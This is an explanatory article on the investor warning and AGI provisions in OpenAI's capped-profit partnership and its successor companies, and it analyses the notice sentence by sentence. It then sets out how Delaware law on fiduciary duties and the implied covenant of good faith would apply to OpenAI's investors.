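# The investor warning and the AGI provisions in OpenAI's 2019 partnership agreement and its successors

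## The company, its documents and the people who signed them

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it in December 2015 as a charity. In March 2019 it announced a profit-making company through which it meant to raise billions of dollars. The papers that investors and employees signed to join that company opened with a warning, in a purple box, that the mission came before profit and that there might never be a profit. Microsoft, which began investing in July 2019, also accepted that its rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived.

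Companies routinely warn investors that they may lose their money. They much less often say that they have no duty to try to make a profit for investors, and it was odd for OpenAI to say so when it wanted to raise so much. How seriously to take the warning depends partly on what sort of company people were joining and exactly what they signed. The public record on both points is less complete than the fame of the purple box would suggest.

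### A charity with a company underneath it

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit corporation. OpenAI began calling it "OpenAI Nonprofit" in 2019, to distinguish it from the new company, and renamed it the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. A nonprofit can take donations but has no shares to sell, and the donations fell far short of the $1 billion in commitments that the founders announced at the launch. In an October 2025 motion in Musk's lawsuit over the turn to profit, OpenAI (2025) put the contributions it received between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million, based on its tax filings. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had estimated that AGI would cost $10 billion to develop, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed in April 2025.

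Both figures come from a defendant with an interest in showing that charity could not pay for the work. But Musk agreed with that premise in December 2018, when he wrote to Altman that the effort needed "billions per year immediately". *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, techyes' copy of a running list of exhibits by Hayden Field of The Verge, includes the email.

OpenAI's solution was a limited partnership, a form that investment funds often use. The general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The limited partners put in money, share in the profits and can lose no more than they put in, and in exchange they have almost no say in management. OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, with OpenAI Nonprofit as the general partner and the investors and employees as the limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled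 the company. Board members with a stake in the partnership could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts.

OpenAI called the result a "capped-profit" company. A profit cap limits the total an investor can receive, and is set as a multiple of the original investment. For first-round investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

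The cap was so high that an investor who made fifty times the original stake, an exceptional result for almost any fund, would have kept all of it. It mattered only if OpenAI created "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and staff, as it expected to. The boxed notice covered the possibility that OpenAI would make no profit.

In the winter of 2022–23 OpenAI rebuilt the structure out of limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC has members instead of partners. None of the members is liable for the company's debts, and they can appoint a manager to run it. For both forms, Delaware law leaves most of the terms to a contract, commonly called the operating agreement in an LLC and formally called the limited partnership agreement in a partnership. The contract sets out who makes decisions, who owes duties to whom, and who gets paid in what order. Investors have few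 rights beyond those it gives them, so its exact wording and date are important here.

The 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, a company through which people held interests in OpenAI, shows how restrictive such a contract can be. Its members seem to have been largely OpenAI employees, since the company could make a member withdraw once neither the member nor the member's family vehicles worked for OpenAI. By default, members earned a quarter of their units on the first anniversary and the rest monthly over the next three years. They could not transfer units without the company's consent. A member who left and failed to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost every unit, including those already earned.

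### The Charter and its definition of AGI

The OpenAI Charter of 9 April 2018 sets out the mission that investors agreed to put first. It is a short statement of principles, with headings such as broadly distributed benefits and long-term safety. It is not the certificate of incorporation that a corporation files with the state, which lawyers often call a "charter". The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

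The definition comes with no test. It has no list of occupations, no threshold for "most", and no limit on how much human supervision a system may have and still count as highly autonomous. That is tolerable in a statement of aims, but less so in a commercial contract where rights worth billions depend on whether a system qualifies. Even OpenAI's own lawyers have departed from the wording. Their counterclaims of April 2025 described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" that can outperform them at most economically valuable work, which leaves out autonomy and adds a comparison of general intelligence.

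OpenAI said in its Charter that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer. In its 2019 announcement, it said that investors might receive less, or nothing, if it did so.

OpenAI did not add this language to the nonprofit's legal purpose until April 2020. The nonprofit's certificate of December 2015 gave its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the benefit of the public. According to OpenAI's motion, the 2020 amendment changed the specific purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. When the first investors joined, the AGI mission was in the Charter and in their own paperwork, but the nonprofit's certificate still had the broader 2015 wording.

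### The entities and their dates

OpenAI used several companies, some at the same time, so a quotation from "OpenAI's operating agreement" is ambiguous without the company's name and the year.

| Entity | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (OpenAI Nonprofit) | Incorporated 8 December 2015 | The controlling charity, now the OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI LP | Formed 19 September 2018 as SummerSafe, L.P.; announced 11 March 2019 | The limited partnership that first took investors' money |
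| Aestas, LLC | Formed 19 September 2018 | A vehicle for holders of interests, largely employees |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Formed 28 December 2022 | OpenAI LP's successor as the vehicle for outside investment |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | 23 January 2023, by conversion of OpenAI LP | The operating company, which employs staff |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Announced 28 October 2025 | The present company, with ordinary shares and no profit caps |

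The last of these is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation still controls it and can appoint and replace its directors.

Most of the earlier dates come from the lawsuit, and the pleadings do not quite agree. Musk's complaint of August 2024, which HackerNoon reprinted, treats OpenAI, L.P. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC as two separate defendants but gives both the same formation date and the same conversion. In OpenAI's reply of April 2025, its lawyers admitted that the partnership began on 19 September 2018 as SummerSafe, L.P. and became OpenAI OpCo, LLC on 23 January 2023. Three paragraphs later they denied that OpenAI OpCo, LLC began on that September day as OpenAI, L.P. and converted afterwards, although their counterclaims in the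 same document asserted nearly the same thing. They gave no reason for the denial, but it was probably about the name, since the partnership began as SummerSafe, L.P. Both sides appear to describe one entity that has had three successive names.

OpenAI's accounts also differ on the year the profit-making company began. *Our structure* gives 2019, and one paragraph of the counterclaims in effect does too, but another paragraph gives September 2018. The company was registered nearly six months before it was announced, and either event could count as its beginning. The earlier date matters for the history of the warning because OpenAI was circulating a version of the warning before the partnership legally existed.

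The general partner's identity is also not entirely clear. A company called OpenAI GP, L.L.C. was formed on the same day in September 2018, and "GP" is the usual abbreviation for general partner. By 2023 the company was the manager of Aestas. The simplest reading is that OpenAI Nonprofit acted through this company and the 2019 announcement left out the extra layer.

### Who signed

OpenAI said in March 2019 that all its investors and employees had signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The company then had around 100 employees. It named Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, as two of its first investors.

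A charitable foundation can easily accept a warning that it may never see a return. Hoffman also sat on OpenAI Nonprofit's board, so he was connected to both sides of the agreement. Khosla Ventures' signature is more telling, because venture capital firms exist to make money for their investors. But its potential return was a hundred times its stake, and an investor can rationally accept such a warning for a chance at that return.

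Microsoft then invested $1 billion in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI declined to disclose its cap. Brockman told him that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and had a right, which it had not yet used, to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had said four months before this deal that all investors sign the mission-first terms. It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft signed them too, but the statement alone does not prove it.

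The April 2023 Aestas, LLC agreement, which carried the notice on its cover, could bind employees who had never signed it. Altman signed it as chief executive of OpenAI GP, which acted both as manager and as the members' attorney-in-fact, meaning that it had authority to sign on their behalf.

OpenAI offered Musk equity, and he declined it. Altman had sent him the proposed terms on 31 August 2018, and Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, forwarded them the same day to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth. In an email quoted by techyes, Birchall called them a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure," which he found hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause. This was a quick reaction from someone in Musk's camp, but Birchall was used to reading investment papers, and the large purple warning at the top of this one did not persuade him that the investors would care about anything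 other than their returns.

### What the public has seen

OpenAI has never officially published a complete partnership or operating agreement for OpenAI LP or OpenAI Global, LLC. The public has had to work from these pieces:

- the term sheet for OpenAI LP that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, which became an exhibit at the 2026 trial
- two excerpts from the partnership's paperwork in the announcement of March 2019, one with the purple notice and one on the nonprofit's control
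- part of the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023
- the notice for OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI displayed on a 2023 version of its structure page

A term sheet summarises the proposed terms of a deal before lawyers write the contract. This one predates the partnership's formation by 19 days, and its warning box contains the advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It is good evidence of what OpenAI was proposing in 2018, but it does not show that the same sentence was also in the agreements that investors signed.

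The Aestas document, by contrast, is a signed contract, but it belongs to a sister company and much of it is missing. The notice on its cover refers readers to Section 6.4 for details. The published pages skip from the cover to the end of Section 6.14, so they omit the clause that would show how the notice worked in practice.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit, in Oakland in the spring of 2026, was the best chance so far of seeing a full agreement. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the advisory jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May, so there was no ruling on what the papers meant. The trial did make many documents public. The exhibits that techyes lists include the term sheet, the Charter and several tax returns, but no complete partnership or operating agreement. However, that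 list ends on 1 May, more than two weeks before the case did. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* mentions very long "business registration" documents among the releases, without identifying them. A full agreement could be among those or the later exhibits.

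## What the boxed notice said, sentence by sentence

The best-known version of the boxed notice is for OpenAI Global, LLC, and OpenAI displayed it on its structure page in 2023. It opens with three starred lines about the risk of investing, followed by a paragraph of five sentences about the company. Some of the notice is prediction, some is advice, and only a small part reads like contract terms, though people tend to quote it all as one long disclaimer.

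### The three starred lines

OpenAI began by calling an investment in the company "high-risk". In the second line, it warned that investors "could lose their capital contribution and not see any return", meaning they could lose all the money they put in. Both lines are predictions that a cautious lawyer might put at the front of any start-up's papers.

The third line is the unusual one. OpenAI wrote that "it would be wise" to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", and partly explained this by predicting that it would be hard to say "what role money will play" once AGI exists.

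A donor gives money without expecting any of it back. An investor who followed the advice would put in only what they could afford to give away, and would consider whether the mission deserved the money as well as whether the company would succeed. An investor who ignored it would break no promise, because OpenAI was only recommending an attitude. Unlike a donor, the investor still got a contractual claim to a share of any payouts, up to the cap. Whether the law could treat the money as a gift depends on tax and securities law.

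Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* recounts that OpenAI had turned to investors because it believed donations would not raise enough, which makes the advice strange. OpenAI probably gave it because it wanted investors' money without their usual expectations. Investors who have been told to expect nothing are in a weak position to complain when the company delays a product for safety, or merges with a competitor and pays out nothing.

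### The five sentences about the company

The paragraph opens with the company's purpose, which is to advance the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". The mission therefore includes getting AGI built as well as making sure that people benefit from it, but OpenAI doesn't have to be the one that builds it. In its Charter, OpenAI said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome. The company could therefore spend its investors' money helping a competitor and still serve its purpose.

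Under the next clause, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This ranking is narrower than people often assume. On its face, it does not put the mission above wages, suppliers' bills or contracts with customers, because these are not obligations to generate a profit.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, quoted the clause in a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and described it as part of a duty to advance the charitable mission "above all else". The clause itself mentions only profit, but OpenAI had encouraged that reading by stating on its 2023 structure page that the operating agreement encoded the "primacy of the mission above all".

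The word "any" leaves open whether the company had an obligation to make a profit. In the next sentence OpenAI denied that it did, stating that the company "may never make a profit" and "is under no obligation to do so". The first half is another prediction, while the second is a disclaimer of duty and belongs with the mission-first clause. The disclaimer makes that clause look redundant, since nothing needs to take precedence over an obligation that doesn't exist. The redundancy was probably deliberate. If a court decided that the company did owe its investors some effort to make money, the clause would still determine which duty the managers had to put first.

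The idea of working without a duty to make money came from the charity, OpenAI Nonprofit. In its tax filing for 2020, which Siviq reproduces, the charity still described its goal as advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the notice, OpenAI asked investors to accept much the same freedom for the company they were funding.

Under the fourth sentence, the company is "free to re-invest any or all of the Company's cash flow" in research and development or related expenses, "without any obligation to the Members". Cash flow is the money that moves through a business. It differs from profit because a company can have spare cash in a year when its accounts show a loss. Investors could not claim cash merely because the company held it. If the company had $1 billion left after paying its bills, it could spend all of it on training the next model, and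 do the same every year after that. The profit cap already limited how much investors could receive, and this sentence meant they were not guaranteed any minimum.

The sentence limits the managers' discretion to spending the cash on research, development and related expenses. "Related expenses" is a loose phrase, but it would be hard to read it as covering, for example, a gift to the managers themselves.

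Employees could make money even if the company reinvested its profits. Under the agreement of Aestas, LLC, the vehicle for their interests, members had no right to a payout when they left, but the manager could organise tender offers in which approved buyers purchased units corresponding to members' vested ones. The manager decided how many units could be sold, at what price, and who could take part. An employee could therefore become rich even if the company never made a profit, provided that the manager allowed a sale and someone wanted to buy.

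The last sentence of the notice refers the reader to Section 6.4 for "additional details", which suggests that the box summarized fuller terms inside the agreement.

### Which sentences look binding

One way to sort the sentences is by whether anyone could break them. Nobody breaches the contract if a predicted loss doesn't happen, and investors are free to ignore advice. The statement of purpose may help a court interpret other terms, but it is too general to require any particular act.

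Unlike the famous line about donations, the ranking of duties and the grant of discretion affect what an investor can complain about. If a member objected that the company had spent its surplus on safety research instead of payouts, the company could answer that the mission came first and that it was free to reinvest the cash. Replying that the member should have viewed the investment as a donation would not help it much. The donation line is therefore probably the least important part of the notice as a contract, and the sentence about cash flow may be one of the most important. How much legal protection these terms gave depends on Section 6.4 and Delaware law.

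### Three versions

The notice differed between documents. The table compares the two 2023 versions with OpenAI's description of the box in the text of its March 2019 announcement. "Not stated" means only that the point does not appear in that text.

| Part of the notice | Kind | OpenAI LP, March 2019 | Aestas, LLC, 10 April 2023 | OpenAI Global, LLC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk investment | Prediction | Not stated | Absent | Present |
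| Possible loss of the whole contribution | Prediction | Financial stakes may suffer, in part or in full | Absent | Present |
| "In the spirit of a donation" | Advice | Not stated | Absent | Present |
| Uncertain role of money after AGI | Prediction | Not stated | Absent | Present |
| Company exists to advance the mission | Statement of purpose | Not stated as a term | Present | Present |
| Mission and Charter before profit | Ranking of duties | Charter comes first, according to OpenAI | Present | Present |
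| May never make a profit | Prediction | Not stated | Present | Present |
| No obligation to make a profit | Ranking of duties | Not stated | Present | Present |
| Freedom to reinvest cash flow | Grant of discretion | Not stated | Present, and extends to OpenAI Global's cash flow | Present |
| Pointer to Section 6.4 | Cross-reference | Not stated | Present | Present |
| Who owes the duty | | Probably the general partner | Aestas, LLC | OpenAI Global, LLC |

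The Aestas notice, headed "IMPORTANT", opens with the statement of purpose and omits all three starred lines. The simplest explanation is that most of Aestas's members were probably employees, and it makes little sense to tell people to view their own pay as a donation. OpenAI displayed the starred lines in the OpenAI Global notice the same year, so their absence here does not show that it had abandoned them.

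The sentence on cash flow also differs. In the Aestas version, the company is free to reinvest "OpenAI Global's (or the Company's) cash flow". This is odd because a vehicle for holding interests would not normally control the cash of the business it has a stake in. It may not have mattered in practice, because OpenAI GP managed Aestas, and the 2023 structure page, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, described the same company as the manager of the profit-making subsidiary.

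Both 2023 versions place the duty on "the Company", but the term refers to a different company in each, so quoting "the Company's duty to this mission" without naming the document leaves it unclear whose duty it was.

#### The 2019 box

OpenAI published the 2019 boxed notice as an image, and the text of the announcement does not repeat the notice's wording, so readers cannot tell from it whether the notice included the donation and post-AGI lines.

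The indirect evidence is mixed on whether the 2019 agreements included the advice about donations. The advice was in the August 2018 term sheet and the 2023 OpenAI Global notice, so it would be unsurprising to find it in a document from the years between. However, OpenAI also used a shorter notice without it, as the Aestas version shows. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that its employee and investor papers started with "big purple boxes like this", so the boxes may have differed, and even a transcript of the picture would give the wording of only one. Writers who date the donation line to the 2019 agreements are making a reasonable guess and should present it as one.

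Below the picture, OpenAI explained whom it meant by "general partner" and "limited partners", so the box very likely used those terms. The duty to the mission therefore probably fell on the general partner, OpenAI Nonprofit. But when OpenAI described the agreements, it wrote of "OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter", which puts the duty on the partnership.

The difference matters because the nonprofit, as a charity, already had a charitable purpose. If the 2019 duty was the nonprofit's, the box was mainly a warning to investors that the manager would not set that purpose aside for their sake. When OpenAI wrote "the Company's duty" in 2023, it assigned the mission to the profit-making company itself.

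Later evidence confirms that the ranking was in the partnership agreement in some form. In its filing for 2021, which ProPublica hosts, OpenAI Nonprofit stated that it had required the agreement to give "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". Exempt purposes are the charitable aims that qualify an organisation for tax exemption. The 2020 filing has the same passage, so the two filings count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is also weaker than it may seem, because a company can decline to maximise profits and still have a duty to earn some. OpenAI disclaimed that duty altogether in 2023.

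Not For Private Gain introduces the mission-first clause as a quotation from the operating agreement, but takes it from the structure page, in a version updated on 28 June 2023. It is therefore not an independent source for the 2023 wording.

### What role money would play

The post-AGI line attracted far more attention than the rest of the notice, and some reports overstated it. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* summarised it as a warning that human-level AI may make money obsolete, but OpenAI said only that the role of money may be hard to know.

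Even that modest claim was awkward for investors because of when they could expect a return. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that it was focusing on new AI technologies rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Under that plan, payouts would have begun only after AGI, and OpenAI could not say what money would be worth by then.

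The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan considered the other possibility, that AGI would not come soon. He wrote in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that investors would then have given OpenAI money and received nothing in return. He had little sympathy for them, since venture capitalists know the risks. Both possibilities make the donation advice look quite sensible, because investors might get no return unless AGI arrives, and the return might not matter if it does.

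But OpenAI departed from the plan by selling products before it had built AGI. NDTV reported the warning alongside a funding round, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, that valued the company at $300 billion. By then an early investor could have a large gain on paper without OpenAI having built AGI or made a profit.

The usual explanation for why a large cash return might be worth little after AGI is abundance. If machines did nearly all the work, most goods could become very cheap and everyone might have plenty. A payout at the cap would then buy more than it does today, but having it would be less of an advantage. If everyone can already afford a comfortable life, an extra billion dollars improves that life less.

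Some things would stay scarce however productive the machines became, such as land in a particular place or influence over other people. Their prices could rise a great deal, and the profit cap would then make them harder for OpenAI's investors to afford. An ordinary shareholder in a company that produced much of the world's wealth would own a share of that wealth, however large it grew, but an OpenAI investor who had reached the cap would have a fixed sum to bid against people whose fortunes were still growing.

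The line also has a darker reading. A claim to cash is only useful while courts enforce contracts and the people in charge respect property. If AGI gave overwhelming power to whoever controlled it, a contract with OpenAI might be worth little. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI listed several ways AGI could cause rapid change, including malicious people subverting AI systems and "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives". In such an economy, investors could be paid in full and still be no better off.

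OpenAI's leaders do not appear to have explained publicly which of these they had in mind. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever defended putting the mission before returns but did not discuss what a return would be worth after AGI. Altman's later remarks about the economy in general come closest, and they mostly fit the idea of abundance. Business Today's *‘–2% interest rates’* (2025) reported his suggestion that interest rates could fall to minus 2%, at which someone who lent $100 for a year would get back $98. He also expected redistribution to increase as society became richer. Keegan's Sherwood News article *Altman* covered a later post in which Altman linked OpenAI's spending on huge data centres to "universal prosperity" and warned that AGI could do "catastrophic harm".

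Negative interest rates would be serious for investors, because they imply that capital is so plentiful that people pay others to look after it. But interest and redistribution only make sense if people still use money, so Altman's forecasts support the notice's cautious wording better than they support the headlines about the end of money.

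## What the notice changed between the company and its investors

Anyone who manages a Delaware partnership or LLC normally has to run it in the interests of the company and its investors. OpenAI wanted its managers to be free to put the mission first, and Delaware law allowed it to give them that freedom by contract. The boxed notice may not have done so. It ranks the company's duties without mentioning the managers', and it refers readers to Section 6.4 for details. OpenAI has never published that section, and no copy appears to have become public in any other way.

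### The usual duties and the freedom to remove them

People who manage a business for others usually owe them fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires managers to inform themselves properly before making decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the business and its investors ahead of their own. In a partnership, these duties fall on the general partner. A guide on the legal site Mondaq cites Delaware cases under which a general partner must exercise due care and manage the partnership in the interests of the partnership and its limited partners. The Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* contains the equivalent rule for LLCs in section 18-1104. The general law on fiduciary duties applies wherever the LLC Act does not provide for a case, so managers owe the duties unless their agreement changes them.

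Under those defaults, OpenAI's manager might have breached its duty of loyalty to investors if it had shelved a profitable product because the product seemed dangerous to the public, or if it had helped a competitor build AGI first.

However, section 18-1101(c) of the LLC Act allows an agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate a manager's duties, including fiduciary duties. Section 17-1101(d) of the Limited Partnership Act gives partnerships the same freedom, so OpenAI's change from a partnership to LLCs in the winter of 2022–23 made little difference on this point.

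An agreement can use this freedom in very different ways. It can eliminate the duties altogether, leaving investors with only the rights in the contract. It can keep the duties but let managers favour the mission when it conflicts with profit. Or it can give managers a new duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI had created such a duty by changing the LLC's fiduciary duties to match those of the nonprofit. The group relied on the mission-first clause, and the word "duty" in that clause supports its reading. But a lawyer could have written the same words only to protect OpenAI from its investors, without giving anyone a new right to sue. Section 6.4 might show which reading is correct.

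Managers also have a defence that does not require a waiver. Under section 18-1101(d), they are not liable for breach of fiduciary duty when they rely in good faith on the agreement's provisions, unless the agreement says otherwise. Even if Section 6.4 left every duty in place, a manager who relied in good faith on the freedom to reinvest would have had a good defence, provided that this freedom was a provision of the agreement and not only a statement on its cover.

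### The duty that a contract cannot remove

Under both statutes, an agreement can remove every fiduciary duty but not the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware law reads into every contract. The covenant is much narrower than a general duty to be fair. Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm, explains that it requires a party to act in good faith towards the contract's terms and purpose, whereas a fiduciary must deal fairly with the company and its members. A manager can therefore treat investors harshly without breaching the covenant, if the contract allows it.

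In *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the covenant even though the partnership agreement had waived fiduciary duties. The general partner of Regency, a natural gas partnership, wanted to merge it with another partnership that had the same ultimate owner, which was an obvious conflict of interest. The agreement offered ways to protect such a deal from lawsuits, including approval by an independent committee or by a majority of the outside investors.

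The general partner obtained both approvals. But Adrian Dieckman, an investor, said that one of the committee's two members had begun reviewing the merger while still a director of an affiliated company. The member resigned from that company's board just before joining the committee, and returned to the board on the day the merger closed. The general partner sent investors a 165-page document that described the committee as independent and mentioned none of this.

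The lower court dismissed the case because nothing in the agreement expressly prohibited the general partner from misleading investors. The Supreme Court, accepting Dieckman's allegations as true for the purposes of the appeal, reversed. It held that the agreement's approval procedure implied a promise not to obtain the approvals by deception, and that this promise was too obvious to need writing down. It also warned investors that, once an agreement waives fiduciary duties, the contract may be "the exclusive source of protective rights".

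Investors who prove a breach do not always get their money. One example is the long dispute over Boardwalk, a pipeline partnership controlled by Loews Corporation. Boardwalk's general partner had the right to buy out the public investors if a law firm gave an opinion that the partnership's tax status was likely to seriously reduce the rates it could charge. The general partner obtained an opinion and bought them out in 2018 for about $1.5 billion. After a trial, the Court of Chancery found that the law firm had not given its opinion in good faith and awarded the investors about $690 million.

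The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the award in 2022. The partnership agreement excused the general partner from paying damages unless it had acted in bad faith or committed fraud or wilful misconduct. The agreement also conclusively presumed good faith when the general partner reasonably relied on professional advice, and a second law firm had advised that the first opinion was acceptable. In *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2025), the court's majority held that the general partner had breached the agreement, but the investors still could not collect damages from the general partner. They could pursue a separate claim that Loews and related companies had interfered with the contract. The majority did not decide the investors' implied-covenant claim because it had found a breach of the written terms.

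An OpenAI investor would therefore need to see the clauses on liability as well as Section 6.4. Under section 18-1101(e), an LLC agreement can excuse managers from damages for breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, but not for a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant. The available pages of the Aestas agreement refer to a right to indemnification in Section 9.2, meaning that the company would cover certain losses or legal costs, but that section is also missing.

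### Whether the cover is part of the contract

The notice could still be a binding term even though it is on the cover. Section 18-101 of Delaware's LLC Act allows an LLC agreement to consist of several writings and to incorporate others. The Aestas notice is in the same document as the signatures, under the agreement's title and date.

The notice looks a little like a recital, one of the "whereas" paragraphs in which parties explain why they are making a contract. Delaware courts generally use recitals to interpret unclear operative terms, and follow the operative terms if the two conflict. The notice's opening sentence, on why the company exists, would fit in a recital, but the sentence on reinvestment would not, because it leaves the company free to reinvest without any obligation to the members.

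The rest of the Aestas, LLC cover gives a better clue to how the lawyers were using the cover. A warning beneath the notice covers the sale of interests in the company and refers readers to Section 7 for further restrictions. Section 7 is among the published pages, and it contains detailed rules about consent, legal opinions, costs and void transfers that a reader couldn't guess from the cover. If Section 6.4 relates to the notice in the same way, the notice summarizes the subject fairly but leaves out the detailed terms.

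Delaware courts read a contract as a whole and try to give every part of it effect. In the 2025 Boardwalk ruling, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument that a bad-faith legal opinion was sufficient if another firm had called it acceptable, because that would have made the investors' protection "toothless". A court would try to give effect to both the notice and Section 6.4.

If the notice on the cover conflicted with Section 6.4, the section would probably prevail. FindLaw's *Interpretation of Limited Partnership and Limited Liability Company Agreements Under Delaware Law* describes a Chancery decision that applied the usual rule that specific language overrides general language. Suppose Section 6.4 let the company reinvest its cash only after paying members enough to cover their taxes on its profits. An investor could then insist on that payment, even though the notice refers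 to "any or all" of the cash flow.

The same decision resolved ambiguities against the general partners who had drafted the agreement. In *Dieckman*, the court explained that, for a publicly traded partnership, it chooses the reading that best fits what an investor would reasonably expect from the text of the document. It also cited an earlier case that applied similar reasoning to people who join a business after others have written its agreement. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position, while Microsoft was able to negotiate. The rule is less useful to OpenAI's investors, however, because their documents included a notice that there might never be a profit, which lowered what they could reasonably expect.

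The notice's biggest weakness as a waiver is that it never mentions fiduciary duties. Delaware courts expect an agreement to be plain when it removes them. The notice gives the mission priority over the *company's* obligation to make a profit, but the duties of care and loyalty belong to the people or entities that manage the company. The notice alone probably does not show that OpenAI GP, the manager, owed investors no duty of loyalty. If OpenAI removed that duty, it probably did so in Section 6.4 or in another clause that the public has not seen.

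### Ten million dollars and no payout

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into the company under the 100-times cap and is entitled to 1 per cent of any payout. After paying its bills, the company has $500 million left each year for eight years. If it paid all of this out, the investor would receive $5 million a year, or $40 million in total. Instead, the managers spend the whole $4 billion on research and larger models, and the investor gets nothing.

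To claim breach of contract, an investor would need to show that the company broke a promise. The cap doesn't promise a payout, because it sets only a maximum. The sentence on cash flow expressly allows what the managers did. The investor's strongest claim would rest on a clause elsewhere that made certain payouts compulsory, and the Aestas agreement may have had such clauses. When members left, the company could require them to give up their legal claims, except claims over payouts that the agreement had "required" and that the company had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That exception implies that the company could owe its members a payout in some circumstances. OpenAI Global's agreement may or may not have had similar terms.

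The fiduciary claim would be weak even if the managers owed the usual duties. They took none of the money, and spending profits on growth is an ordinary business decision that courts rarely second-guess. The investor could object that the managers spent the profits to benefit humanity rather than the investor. The managers would reply that they relied in good faith on the agreement, and that larger models might make the company more valuable anyway.

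That leaves the implied covenant, which courts use to fill gaps that the parties did not anticipate, and there is hardly one here. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, describes a 2018 case in which members of an LLC without fiduciary duties tried to use the covenant to challenge a sale. The court pointed out that the amounts due to each class of members, and the incentives these created, were clear on the face of the agreement.

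The Delaware Supreme Court also read the implied covenant narrowly in January 2026, in a dispute over milestone payments that Johnson & Johnson had promised to the former shareholders of Auris Health. *Delaware Supreme Court Explains the Limits of the Implied Covenant*, from Reed Smith, reports that the lower court had awarded more than $1 billion, including interest. The Supreme Court reversed the part of the award that rested on the covenant because the change in regulation was foreseeable (*Regulatory Shift Was Foreseeable*, 2026). If the covenant doesn't apply to a foreseeable change in regulation, it surely doesn't apply to reinvestment that OpenAI announced on the cover.

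The covenant also protects only what an investor reasonably expected when it signed. A company could therefore cite the advice about donations as evidence that an investor had no good reason to count on a return.

The investor would have a somewhat better case if the managers left the $4 billion in the bank, because the notice allows the company to reinvest its cash in research and related expenses, and leaving it in the bank is neither. A court might ask whether the managers had acted arbitrarily and deprived the investor of what it had bargained for. They would have a strong reply if they were saving for a data centre, but a much weaker one if they had no plan for the money.

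#### If the money goes to insiders

Now suppose the managers spend $3 billion on research and pay the other $1 billion to a consulting firm that they own and that does no work. The mission-first clause would not justify the payment, because enriching themselves does nothing for the mission, and the freedom to reinvest would not cover it either. But the reinvestment sentence only permits spending on research and does not expressly prohibit other spending, so a contract claim would be stronger if another clause restricted deals with insiders.

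If the duty of loyalty was still in force, the investor would have an easy case. If the agreement had eliminated it, the investor would have to rely on the implied covenant, and could argue that a promise not to loot the company is at least as obvious as the promise in *Dieckman*. A more recent Chancery decision would also help. *Delaware Chancery Clarifies Implied Covenant Limits* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court found that using a gap in a contract to "intentionally harm" the other party may breach the covenant.

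The managers could cite cases in which insiders did better than everyone else and still won in court. In *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, the private equity investors who held the majority of an LLC negotiated different terms for themselves in a merger. An amendment to the LLC agreement then removed the minority's right to join transactions on the same terms as the majority. *Del. Supreme Affirms Two Chancery Court M&A Decisions* (2025) reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed the minority's implied-covenant claims and the Supreme Court affirmed. Sidley's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026) likewise describes courts strictly enforcing agreements that waive fiduciary duties and permit self-interested conduct.

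Those insiders were dividing the proceeds of real transactions, though, and a payment for no work is much harder to defend. The investor would probably win unless the agreement permitted self-dealing in very broad terms. Even if it won, it might be disappointed. The $1 billion belonged to the company, so the investor would normally have to sue on the company's behalf, and the company would get the money back and could spend all of it on research.

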